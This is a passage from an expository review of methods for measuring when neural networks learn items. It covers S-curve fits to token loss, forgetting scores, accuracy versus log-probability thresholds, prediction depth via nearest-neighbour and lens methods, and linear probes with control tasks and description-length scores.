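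In all three designs, relatively few tokens had late learning times, and the distribution roughly followed a power law. When Wang and colleagues aligned the drops by their centres, the average drop had nearly the same shape at every stage of training and for seven kinds of text. These kinds differed mainly in when the model learned them. For example, it learned general web text early and code late. Wang and colleagues could reproduce how fast the overall loss fell by placing the same standard drop at each token's learning time and adding up the drops. In further tests with a 19-million-parameter model, this reconstruction accounted for 95.5 to 98.8 per cent of the variation in that rate.

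Those percentages describe the sum over all tokens, where errors in the learning times of single tokens could largely cancel out. An artificial task tests individual learning times better. In this task, a small model solved arithmetic problems of ten difficulty levels, each with a one-token answer. The loss on nearly all of these answers starts at the same chance level and has a floor near zero, so unequal floors are hardly a problem.

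Wang and colleagues trained one model on an even mix of difficulties and another mostly on easy problems. The orders in which the two models learned the test problems had a correlation of 0.87, and they differed more for problems learned late. The correlation covers only the 5,955 of 10,000 test problems that both models learned during the measurement period. It excludes any problems that only one model learned, where the two orders may have differed most.

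They then resumed the first run from steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000, each time giving extra weight to problems from one narrow band of learning times. Bands close to the step at which training resumed helped most, and bands far from it made little difference. With a larger share of well-chosen problems, the model reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. It learned individual problems earlier, but the loss on each fell no more sharply. This is good evidence that τ can be used to identify the problems a network can learn next, at least in groups, though the task is much cleaner than ordinary text.

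The slope of the fitted curve can matter as much as its centre. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) fitted curves to the surprisal of words in GPT-2 models trained on 24 million words of speech to children. On a logarithmic scale of training data, the slopes clustered around 1. At that slope, the middle 80 per cent of the drop in surprisal takes an 81-fold increase in data, so a single learning time describes the process poorly. For children, Frank estimated slopes of 10.6 to 13.3, so a child's chance of saying a given word rises from 10 to 90 per cent while the child's age increases by at most half.

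### When the S-curve does not fit

A curve-fitting program will return a centre even when the data contain only part of an S-shaped curve. Chang and Bergen considered using the centre as the age of acquisition but rejected it because of words like "for". In one of their LSTMs, the best-fitting curve for "for" started from a surprisal of 156,753.5 bits, although chance was 14.9 bits. The measured drop covered only the tail of this curve, and the centre was at 10^(−9.6) steps, before the first update. Using chance and the lowest measured surprisal as the two ends avoids such results. Wang and colleagues handle incomplete curves by putting tokens with very early or very late drops in separate categories.

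A different problem arises when surprisal falls in two stages. Language models first learn how common each word is and only later how its probability depends on the context. Chang and Bergen found that many curves therefore first moved towards the surprisal predicted by the word's overall frequency alone. For a rare word such as "lollipop", that surprisal is higher than chance level, so the curve rose before it fell.

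The halfway rule can date either stage, depending on small differences in the floor. Suppose two words each make up one in 1,000 words of text, so that both curves pause at about 10 bits. If the first has a floor of 6 bits, its halfway level is 10.4 bits, which the model passes just by learning the word's frequency. If the second has a floor of 4 bits, its halfway level is 9.4 bits, which the model can reach only by using the context. The second word may get a much later learning time even if the two curves were identical until well after the pause. In the same LSTM, "for" has a floor of 4.4 bits, so its halfway level corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 800. "For" is more common than that in English, so the model can reach this level from frequency alone, and the word's age of acquisition is weak evidence that the model knew where to use it.

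*Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (Ma, Wang and Chai, 2024) found the same pause and replaced the single S-curve with a double one that falls, levels off and falls again. The level of the fitted pause corresponded closely to the surprisal expected from word frequency, so the extra step seems to describe something real. But a double curve has two centres, so researchers still have to decide which stage counts as learning the word.

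Ma and colleagues' results show how much this decision can matter. They compared ways of training a small model with the help of a teacher model. In one, the small model learned from the teacher's demonstrations, and in another it also learned from its own attempts at completing sentences. Both alternated with ordinary training on text. For 345 words from the children's checklist, with books as the training text, the model that also learned from its own attempts was faster by the halfway rule, taking about 290 steps against 460. But it was slower when the learning times were averaged over ten thresholds, from 50 to 95 per cent of the way from the highest surprisal to the lowest, taking about 1,290 steps against 930, so its advantage was confined to the early part of learning.

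### Curves that rise again

Some loss curves fall, rise and fall again, and no S-curve can fit that shape. Wang and colleagues let Δ be negative, so their formula can also describe a token whose loss goes up. In that case τ marks when the model got worse at predicting the token, so anyone using these learning times needs to check the sign of Δ first.

Chang and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve, a generalised additive model with 25 connected line segments, to each token in each of five training runs with 222 checkpoints each. They defined a token's age of acquisition as the point where its curve first crossed the halfway level.

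They measured forgetting separately, by adding up all the rises along the curve. Suppose a token starts at 15.6 bits, falls to 9, climbs back to 12 and finally drops to 4. Its halfway level is 9.8 bits, so the model acquires it during the first fall, and the rise from 9 to 12 gives it a forgetting score of 3 bits. If the first fall had stopped at 10 bits, the age of acquisition would have moved to the final drop. The age of acquisition is the loss-based counterpart of the first-correct time, and the forgetting score helps show when the first crossing did not last.

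The standard deviation of a token's surprisal over the last quarter of training measures how stable the predictions are within a run, and the average squared distance between the token's fitted curves in different runs measures how stable they are across runs. Chang and colleagues also recorded the average surprisal over the last quarter, which distinguishes tokens that the model forgot and relearned from tokens that it never learned.

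Of the 269 tokens with some of the highest forgetting scores and lowest final surprisals, 92 per cent had a sudden rise in surprisal of more than 2.5 bits, from which the model later recovered. Another 32 tokens had very low forgetting scores but very high final surprisals, and 78 per cent of these stayed within 20 per cent of their starting surprisal. A low forgetting score can therefore mean either that the model retained what it learned or that it learned nothing.

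A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93 per cent of other tokens, so these ups and downs were not simply noise. The runs had different starting weights and processed the data in different orders, so the sudden changes cannot have come from the particular text that a model had just processed. Chang and colleagues conclude that some things can be learned only after others.

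Surprisal can rise even when a model has not lost knowledge. For example, a model that gives "the" a high probability everywhere will have low surprisal wherever "the" comes next. As it learns to use context, it may move some of that probability to other plausible words. This improves its predictions overall but raises its surprisal at some occurrences of "the".

Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, also measured surprisal in places where a word does not occur. This catches a model that predicts "the" everywhere, which would do well if tested only where "the" occurs. They found that several of their measures, including Chang and Bergen's average surprisal, did not fall steadily enough for a simple threshold, so they counted a word as learned when its curve settled, meaning that neighbouring values became close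 together. Some curves never settled. A curve can also settle at a poor level, so this rule identifies when a curve stops changing, much as Baldock and colleagues' rule does for answers.

Surprisal may also be the wrong measure for some kinds of word knowledge. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) points out that "dog" can be surprising in one sentence and expected in another, whether or not the model has learned the word. The paper proposes testing instead whether a model can tell real words from invented ones.

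### Loss against accuracy

Even where surprisal is a suitable measure, it can indicate that a model has learned a task long before the model can do anything useful. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers on eight tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, each at three levels of difficulty, and compared two rules for when a model had learned a task. The first rule used the first of at least three consecutive checkpoints with accuracy of 50 per cent or more. The second used the point at which the average log-probability of the right answer's tokens had gone halfway from its initial to its final value and stayed there for three checkpoints. The log-probability rule gave a time 3 to 15 times earlier, when accuracy was typically between 0 and 15 per cent.

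Much of this gap comes from the logarithm. Billa's models had a vocabulary of 41 characters, so an untrained model gives the correct character a probability of about 1 in 41. If training raises that probability to nearly 1, the halfway point on a logarithmic scale is 1/√41, or 16 per cent. With a vocabulary of 30,000, the halfway point would be 0.6 per cent. The second column of the table shows the same calculation for other thresholds.

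| Share of the way from initial to final log-probability | Probability of the right character (calculated) | Typical accuracy (Billa) | Hard tasks with the internal change first (Billa, 85 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | 0–10% | 0% |
| 50% | 16% | 0–15% | 22% |
| 75% | 40% | 30–65% | 78% |
| 90% | 69% | 50–90% | 100% |

The last column shows that the choice of rule can change the answer to a scientific question. Billa wanted to know whether a new ability follows a sharp fall and recovery in the number of dimensions that the network's internal activations effectively use. For hard tasks in the 85-million-parameter model, the low point came before learning in 89 per cent of cases by the accuracy rule, but only 22 per cent by the halfway rule.

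Billa prefers accuracy because at the halfway point the model cannot yet do the task. That is a good reason if "learned" means "able to do", but it does not show that the internal change comes before all progress on the task. A stricter criterion gives a later learning time, so any given early event is more likely to come before it.

### Why long answers seem to be learned late

Accuracy is biased against longer answers when an answer gets credit only if all its tokens are right. If a model produces each token correctly with probability p, given that the earlier ones were right, it gets an answer of n tokens right with probability p^n. An accuracy of 50 per cent therefore requires p to be 0.50 for a one-token answer, 0.87 for five tokens and 0.93 for ten.

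Suppose p, the probability of getting each token right, rises along the same S-curve for every answer, passing 0.50 at step 10,000 and 0.73 at step 12,000. The model then reaches 50 per cent accuracy at step 10,000 on one-token answers, about step 13,800 on five-token answers and about step 15,300 on ten-token answers. Ranking the skills by accuracy puts those with short answers first, although the model improved on all of them at the same rate. The ten-token skill also seems to appear suddenly, because its accuracy is only 0.1 per cent at step 10,000, when the model already gets half of the individual tokens right.

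Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this criticism well known in 2023 when discussing "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they argued that nonlinear or discontinuous scores produce the apparent jumps, while linear or continuous scores show smooth and predictable improvement. They objected to treating a jump in accuracy as evidence of a sudden change in the model, not to using accuracy itself. The same reasoning applies to learning times, since a score that exaggerates jumps between model sizes will also exaggerate them between checkpoints.

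All-or-nothing scoring does not explain every jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had already found jumps on three tasks using scores that give partial credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that partial credit may reward a wrong answer for resembling the right one. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is more directly relevant to learning times. It tested checkpoints on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) all began to improve only when the model's overall loss on its training text had fallen below a certain level. Multiple-choice answers are short, so multiplying many token probabilities can't have caused this delay.

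*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) measured the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, a continuous score designed to match all-or-nothing marking. On addition problems that tested generalisation to other lengths, training runs with different seeds still fell into separate clusters of good and bad results, so the all-or-nothing score alone did not cause the clusters.

A smooth curve doesn't prove that learning was gradual either. A continuous score removes the distortion caused by a pass mark, but averaging it over many questions can hide abrupt changes on individual questions, as averaging over tokens did for Wang and colleagues.

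For someone who needs the correct answer, however, the pass mark may be what matters. Per-digit loss is a good measure of a model's progress, but a model that gets each digit of a ten-digit sum right 90 per cent of the time gives the correct sum only 35 per cent of the time.

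## Prediction depth: where in the network an answer is settled

The criteria so far follow a network through training, so they need saved checkpoints, but prediction depth needs only one trained network. It is the layer at which the network's answer for an item is settled, rather than the time in training when the network learned the item. Each layer turns the previous layer's output into a list of numbers, called activations, and the last layer gives the answer. An item is shallow if the final answer can already be predicted from its activations after the first few layers, and deep if this is possible only near the last layer.

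Baldock and colleagues, who introduced prediction depth, found that networks tend to learn examples early in training if their answers are settled in the early layers. If depth and learning time are closely enough related, depth could replace learning time for the many models whose developers never released checkpoints.

### One photograph through six layers

The calculation has four steps:

1. Run every training photograph through the finished network and store its activations after each chosen layer, along with its label. The raw pixels count as layer 0.
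2. Run the photograph of interest through the network. At each layer, find the 30 training photographs with the most similar activations.
3. Take the most common label among those 30 as the answer at that layer. This is a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 30.
4. Find the earliest layer from which all the classifiers, up to the last, agree with the network's final answer. That layer is the prediction depth.

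The table follows an invented photograph through a six-layer network whose final answer is "frog".

| Layer | Frog neighbours | Cat neighbours | Deer neighbours | All others | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pixels) | 6 | 5 | 11 | 8 | deer |
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 | frog |
| 2 | 10 | 13 | 3 | 4 | cat |
| 3 | 14 | 12 | 2 | 2 | frog |
| 4 | 19 | 9 | 1 | 1 | frog |
| 5 | 26 | 4 | 0 | 0 | frog |
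| 6 (output) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | frog |

The prediction depth is 3. The classifier at layer 1 also gives "frog", but the one at layer 2 gives "cat", so layer 1 does not count. This is the lasting-correct rule applied to layers instead of checkpoints, and it is just as sensitive to a single lapse. If two of the 13 cats at layer 2 had been frogs, the vote would have been 12 to 11 for "frog" and the depth would have been 1.

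Step 4 does not use the true label. Baldock and colleagues considered using it, but the last classifier would then disagree with the label of any held-out photograph that the network gets wrong, and they would have needed a second rule for those photographs. They preferred to use one rule for every photograph. The drawback is that a wrong answer gets a depth just as a right one does. Their "iteration learned" (the training step from which the network's answer no longer changes) has the same drawback.

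They also considered replacing nearest neighbours with logistic regression, which fits a weight to each activation. On CIFAR-10, logistic regression could separate the whole training set by class after the first convolution of VGG16, a standard image network, so almost every training photograph would have had about the same depth. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no weights to fit, so it succeeds only where the network has already brought photographs of the same class together.

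Changing k between 3, 10 and 30 made little difference to the classifiers' accuracy, about as much as training the network with a different seed. But accuracy is an average over thousands of photographs, and the depth of a single photograph can still depend on one or two neighbours, as in the table. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which uses prediction depth in an interactive tool, speeds up the search with approximate neighbours and compressed activations, and these shortcuts could also change the depths of individual examples.

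### Results from 3,300 networks

Baldock and colleagues used three network designs, the convolutional ResNet18 and VGG16 and a fully connected network with seven hidden layers. They trained each design on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). For each of the 12 pairings of design and dataset, they trained 250 networks, each on a random 90 per cent of the training images, and then 25 more on the full training set. Each image was therefore held out from about 25 of the 250 networks and used to train the rest.

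Average prediction depth in ResNet18 was lowest for Fashion MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which matches how most people would rank the tasks by difficulty. Images with low prediction depth were typical of their class, while those with the highest were mislabelled or visually confusing. Depths agreed well between random seeds. They also agreed better between the two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, than between VGG16 and the fully connected network. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the order in which networks learn examples.

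Depth also indicates how much an answer depends on chance. For each photograph, Baldock and colleagues found the most common answer among the networks that had not trained on it, and measured the share of those networks that gave this answer. The smallest share at each average depth fell linearly as depth increased. Networks almost always agreed on the shallowest photographs, even when their shared answer was wrong. Agreement varied on deep photographs, so depth sets only a minimum level of agreement.

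A separate test measured prediction depth and agreement in different networks. The depth of a test photograph in one ResNet18 network predicted how well 24 other networks agreed on it. Answers settled in earlier layers were also more likely to be correct.

Baldock and colleagues' main result on learning order was that average learning time rose with prediction depth in all 12 pairings, for both training and held-out photographs. In their experiment with randomised labels, the classifiers in the early layers of VGG16 tended to give mislabelled photographs their original labels, and those in later layers gave the assigned ones. The network's own answers had changed in the same order during training.

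### Four kinds of difficulty

A photograph can have one depth in networks that trained on it and a very different one in networks that did not. Baldock and colleagues used the two depths to distinguish four extremes, shown here with the birds they found in CIFAR-10:

| | Shallow in training | Deep in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Shallow when held out** | Easy: small garden birds | Looks like a different class: birds in flight against a blue sky, which resemble aeroplanes |
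| **Deep when held out** | Ambiguous unless the label is given: ostriches | Ambiguous: unclear pictures and rare kinds of bird |

A network that has not trained on a particular photograph of a bird against a blue sky settles on "aeroplane" in its early layers. If the photograph is in the training set, the network has to connect it with other birds, which happens only in late layers. Mislabelled photographs behave in the same way. An example's prediction depth was usually similar whether it was in the training set or held out, as long as the most common answer when it was held out was correct. The large differences appeared when that answer was wrong.

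Researchers who compare depth with learning time must therefore measure both in networks where the photograph had the same role. Otherwise, a bird that looks like an aeroplane could have a shallow depth but a late learning time, even if the two measures matched perfectly within each role.

For the 100 photographs closest to the ostrich type, ResNet18 was right 25 per cent of the time when they were held out, while the nearest-neighbour classifier at layer 4 was right 98 per cent of the time. The way Baldock and colleagues picked these photographs makes the improvement less surprising. They picked them partly for being shallow in training, meaning that the early classifiers already matched the network's answer, which for a training photograph is usually the given label. The selection therefore favoured photographs that early layers classify correctly. The selection also requires training on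 each photograph with its label, so nobody could use it to decide which layer to trust for a new photograph.

### Can depth replace learning time?

Comparisons of depth with learning time largely use averages over many networks, and these averages can correlate strongly even when the values from a single network do not. Suppose the underlying depths and learning times of a set of photographs have a correlation of 0.9, but half of the variance in each measure in any one network is independent random noise. The correlation within one network would be 0.45. Averaging each measure over 25 networks would raise the correlation to 0.87.

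Noise of this size is plausible. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024) compared difficulty scores over 40 training runs of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and found that, for every score, the rank of most photographs varied from run to run. When the scores were averaged over five runs and used to split the photographs into an easy half and a hard half, 5 to 20 per cent of the photographs still changed halves depending on which runs were averaged.

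Depth is also a coarse measure. Baldock and colleagues' ResNet18 has only 11 possible depths, from 0 to 10, for the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10, so thousands of them share the same depth in a single network. On Fashion MNIST, most items are settled at layer 0, where the classifier compares raw pixels, so they have the same depth regardless of the order in which the network learned them.

Prediction depth may partly reflect the output margin, the gap between the scores of the two highest-scoring classes. In 25 VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average depth of a test photograph had a correlation of -0.70 with the logarithm of its margin. Baldock and colleagues therefore tried to reduce the margins to see whether depths increased.

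Standard training uses cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the right class's lead over the others (the margin) grows. One experiment, which trained a network to tell horses from deer in 4,096 CIFAR-10 photographs, instead used a loss that is zero as soon as the right class scores highest. It also used the whole training set at every step, rather than small random batches, and a very low learning rate. With these changes, the average margin fell from 16 to 0.0002, and the network separated the two classes only in its last layers. In earlier layers, the nearest-neighbour classifiers did little better than in an untrained network. Changing only the loss, or only the optimiser settings, did not have this effect.

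The altered network was also less accurate, at 69.5 per cent against 87.6, so the margin may not have been the only cause. Still, the result shows that the training method can move decisions to later layers for a whole dataset. Two networks could learn the same photographs in the same order but settle them at different layers, so a depth of 8 in one network and 4 in another doesn't show that the first learned the photograph later.

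### The same test in a language model

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, compared prediction depth with learning time within a single network, Pythia-12B, so their correlations do not depend on averaging over runs. They measured learning time by finding when the model's answer to each multiple-choice question stopped changing across 143 evenly spaced checkpoints. Depth was the layer of the final checkpoint after which the answer stopped changing.

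Measuring prediction depth requires a way to get an answer from a middle layer. In a transformer, each layer adds to the values in a list of numbers, and a final step turns this list into a probability for every token. The simplest method, the logit lens, applies the final step to the list after an earlier layer. This can misread early layers, which may store information in a different form. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens first adjusts the list with a linear transformation, trained separately for each layer so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final output.

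The table gives the rank correlation between depth and learning time for five of the 11 tasks.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| PiQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 0.585 | -0.340 |
| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 0.498 | 0.277 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.409 | -0.099 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 0.156 | 0.347 |

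With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on every task, with a median of 0.53. If both measures have roughly bell-shaped distributions and no ties, a correlation of 0.53 means that depth and learning time rank two randomly chosen questions in the same order about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This is useful evidence of a link, but the correlation is too weak for depth to replace learning time for individual questions.

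The logit lens reverses the result on QQP, so that questions learned late tend to have small depths, even though the model, questions and learning times are the same. The tuned lens had the higher correlation on eight of the 11 tasks, but its depths are not final either. In a 2025 revision of their paper, Belrose and colleagues describe the lenses they had released as severely undertrained, as Riccio and Maturo (2026) note in *The Depth of a Prediction*.

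On LogiQA, the final model answered 21.4 per cent of questions correctly, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Depth and learning time still had a correlation of 0.498, because both measure how early the model settles on its final answer, right or wrong. Some of the correlation on such tasks could come from a default answer. If both the early checkpoints and the early layers of the final model favour "yes" on every question, questions whose final answer is "yes" will tend to have early learning times and small depths, even if they are no easier than the others. If the early checkpoints favour "yes" but the early layers favour "no", the correlation could be negative.

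Depth seems even less suitable for comparing whole skills. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) measured how many layers contribute substantially to a model's output, and found about the same number for everyday language questions, primary-school mathematics and competition mathematics. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that models use no more depth for the later steps of an arithmetic problem than for the earlier ones. These results are averages over tasks and use a different measure of depth, so they are compatible with Belrose and colleagues' correlations across questions within a task.

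The training method seems to matter here too. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on reasoning problems that require following a chain of relations. Models fine-tuned without much constraint reached plausible answers in earlier layers when the problem was easier, but those fine-tuned in a way that preserved their general language ability did not.

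A pattern in depth can appear without any learning. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to find the layer after which a model's top-ranked token stays the same, then did the same for the tokens ranked below it. In GPT2-XL, the top token tended to become fixed first, then the second, then the third. They found a similar order in a vision model and a speech model, but also in a copy of GPT2-XL with random weights. One possible reason is that the highest scores in a large vocabulary tend to be further apart than those just below them, so a small change in a late layer is less likely to displace the top token. An untrained network has no learning times, so researchers who find an orderly pattern in depth need to check whether an untrained copy shows it too.

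### Where an answer becomes readable

Researchers can define the layer at which an answer is settled in several ways, which correspond closely to the criteria for learning time. Prediction depth is based on the last change of answer across the layers. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) instead counts a token as settled when the probabilities at a layer are within a fixed threshold of the final ones. It uses the share of tokens that settle in late layers as a measure of reasoning effort.

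Riccio and Maturo tried a relative threshold, the layer by which a word's surprisal had completed 90 per cent of its total change. In their ten language models, 60 to 89 per cent of words reached this level only in the last fifth of the layers, so the measure hardly distinguished between them. They therefore took the average position of all the changes, weighted by size, and called it the resolution depth. If sᵢ is the surprisal after layer i of a network with L layers, then

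resolution depth = Σ vᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|, where vᵢ = (i − ½)/L.

For example, suppose a word's surprisal is 12 bits at the input of a four-layer network, then 6, 5, 5 and 4 bits after the four layers. The changes are 6, 1, 0 and 1 bits, at positions 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, so the resolution depth is 2/8, or 0.25. The 90 per cent rule would put the word at the last layer, because only 7 of the 8 bits of change occur before it.

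Riccio and Maturo tested these measures against the time people took to read 81,957 words of English. Prediction depth did not improve forecasts of reading time based on surprisal and other properties of the words. Resolution depth improved them, but only by about 2 per cent as much as surprisal did, and most of the improvement came from two of the eight reading datasets. This is modest support for using all the layers, just as counting correct checkpoints uses the whole trajectory.

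Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, looked for the layer at which answers to factual questions become readable in four language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The 2,256 questions had 62 possible answers, such as "Argentina". At each layer, Rana averaged the activations for questions to which the model gave the same answer, then checked whether the activations for each new question were closest to the average for the answer the model gave. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this was true of 32 per cent of new questions at layer 14 and 71 per cent at layer 15. The other three models had a similar jump at a single layer, between 62 and 71 per cent of the way through the network.

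Rana notes that trained classifiers do not show the jump, so its sharpness depends on the method. But another experiment suggests that the model does change at that point. Rana took questions that a model had answered wrongly and shifted their activations by the difference between the average activations for the right and wrong answers. Before the jump, this corrected at most 1 per cent of the answers. Nine tenths of the way through the network, it corrected 83 to 97 per cent, while random shifts of the same size corrected 2 to 4 per cent.

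Rana's layer describes a whole set of questions, so it cannot be used to rank individual questions by difficulty, let alone by learning time. It also does not show how much the jump varied within the set, from 41 to 52 percentage points for countries, cities and languages to only 7 to 19 points for sports. Even before the jump, the method could identify 20 to 55 per cent of the answers.

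## Probe accuracy: when information appears inside the network

Rana's method finds the layer at which a finished model's answers become readable. To find when information becomes readable during training, researchers usually train a probe at each checkpoint. The standard choice is a linear probe, which multiplies the activations h by a matrix of weights A and adds a list of constants b. The softmax function then turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

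p(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b).

Suppose we want to know when a language model learned to tell nouns, verbs and other parts of speech apart. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the network at one checkpoint, run labelled sentences through it and store the activations for each word.
2. Train a probe on most of these activations and their labels. Only the probe's weights change.
3. Test the probe on activations from held-out sentences.
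4. Repeat with a new probe at every checkpoint, and record the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes a chosen level, such as 90 per cent.

The date a linear probe gives can be later than when the information appeared. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes information that is present from information that a linear classifier can read, since some of it may need a more complex classifier. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a linear probe can fail even on information stored linearly, if many features share the same activations.

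### Grammar before facts

In *Probing Across Time*, an early large study of this kind, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa, a 125-million-weight language model that learns to fill in hidden words. They saved about 62 checkpoints over a million updates and ran five packages of tests on each. Only one package trains linear classifiers, for tasks such as labelling parts of speech. The other four use the model's own predictions to test grammar, facts, common sense and reasoning. Liu, Wang and colleagues call these four "behavioral probes", although they involve no extra classifier.

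For each test, they recorded how many updates the model needed to reach 97 per cent of its best score. The linear classifiers reached that level within 20 per cent of training, and the grammar tests without a classifier within 36 per cent. Most tests of facts and common sense took more than half of training. Many of the reasoning scores fluctuated or stayed near chance. The order was broadly the same when they trained on encyclopedia articles, news or stories alone, and when they varied the amount of text from 4 to 36 gigabytes.

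The two kinds of grammar test support each other. One package of tests uses no trained classifier, so a classifier cannot have caused the early result there. But the 97 per cent rule, like the halfway rule, gives a learning time even when the model learns nothing. On one reasoning test, in which the model must choose, for example, whether a chicken "never" or "always" has horns, the model did best before training began, so the rule gives a learning time of step 0.

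Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, trained an LSTM language model for 50 epochs and found that probe accuracy hardly changed, although the model's predictions improved. They concluded that such probes were ineffective for studying how a model learns. However, their probes were non-linear, and they measured accuracy at the end of each epoch of 227 million tokens, so it may have risen before the first measurement.

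### Whether the network or the probe learned the task

The main objection to probes is that they can learn the task themselves. A word's activations usually reveal which word it is. Given enough labelled sentences, a probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "eat" a verb, even if the network does not group nouns together. More complex probes do this more easily. In a pilot study, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that probes with a hidden layer scored much higher than linear ones even on an untrained RoBERTa, so the hidden-layer probes were no use for tracking what the model learned.

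Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag from the same 45 parts of speech, so "dog" might always count as a preposition and "cat" as a verb. These tags follow no grammatical pattern, and a probe has to learn them word by word. They then defined

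selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, a linear probe labelled 97.2 per cent of words with the right part of speech and 71.2 per cent with the right random tag. The difference between the two, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The extra layer hardly improved accuracy on parts of speech but made the probe far better at memorising.

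Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between two sets of activations. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The same can happen with checkpoints, as in this invented example:

| Checkpoint | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
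| Step 1,000 | 91% | 85% | 6 points |
| Step 10,000 | 93% | 68% | 25 points |

The model learned parts of speech by step 1,000 if the threshold is 90 per cent accuracy, but between steps 1,000 and 10,000 if it is a selectivity of 20 points. The later date is not necessarily better, because 17 points of the 19-point rise in selectivity come from a fall in control accuracy. The main change may therefore be that individual words became harder to identify from the activations.

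*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection to Hewitt and Liang's measure, which assumes that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. A probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the activations identify the word, so accuracy on random tags also depends on the network. The paper's own method, which uses prompts to get labels, reached about 94 per cent on parts of speech and 74 per cent on random tags. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

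### Counting bits instead of correct answers

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how much effort it takes to learn the labels from the activations. They imagine a sender who has both and a receiver who has only the activations. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels, so a lower score is better.

In the simpler of their two versions, the sender divides n labels into blocks ending at positions t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n. With K possible labels, each label in the first block costs log₂ K bits. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its probabilities to encode the next one, after which they retrain on everything sent so far. The total is

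L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels.

Suppose 1,000 labels, each "singular" or "plural", are split into blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The first block always takes 100 bits to encode. At an early checkpoint, each label in the second block takes 0.9 bits and each label in the third takes 0.2 bits, so the total is 100 + 270 + 120 = 490 bits. At a later checkpoint, they take 0.3 and 0.15 bits, so the total is 100 + 90 + 90 = 280 bits. Probes trained on 400 labels do almost equally well at both checkpoints, but at the later one a probe needs far fewer labels to do well.

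Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo and on a copy with random weights above the word embeddings. A probe on the first layer labelled parts of speech with 97.8 per cent accuracy in the trained model and 95.7 per cent in the random one. The code lengths were much further apart, at 192,000 and 294,000 bits. Code length was also more stable. In a separate test, the probe's random seed affected whether ELMo's first or second layer had the higher accuracy, but the code lengths for the two layers stayed well apart. A researcher using code length to determine when a skill appeared would still have to choose a threshold, but small differences between probes would be less likely to change the answer.

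### Untrained networks, label counts and task difficulty

A probe can score well even on an untrained network, because the network's activations depend on the input. Zhang and Bowman's *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) compared trained LSTMs with one that had random starting weights. When the probes were trained on all the labelled data, the untrained network was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained one on parts of speech, and 8 points behind on supertags, a much finer set of 1,327 grammatical labels. Probes also identified neighbouring words better from the untrained network's activations than from those of any trained network, so they could probably memorise combinations of words and their tags.

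Training sometimes adds almost nothing to probe accuracy. *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) used probes on a transformer for linked data tables, and the probes scored at or near the maximum for every tested property before the transformer was trained. Training the transformer raised the scores by less than 0.014. The input already contained these properties, and the network's design carries the input forward through the layers.

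One remedy is to count only improvement over a₀, the accuracy at step 0, before training. He et al. did this when they tested whether the weights that Pythia-160M uses to score each possible next token separated broad categories of words, such as names of animals. They counted a category as readable once accuracy stayed at or above the larger of 0.55 and a₀ + 0.05 for three checkpoints in a row. All 35 categories met this criterion by step 1,000. The rule can't be used when a₀ is above 0.95, since a probe that starts at 0.96, for example, would have to reach an impossible accuracy of 1.01.

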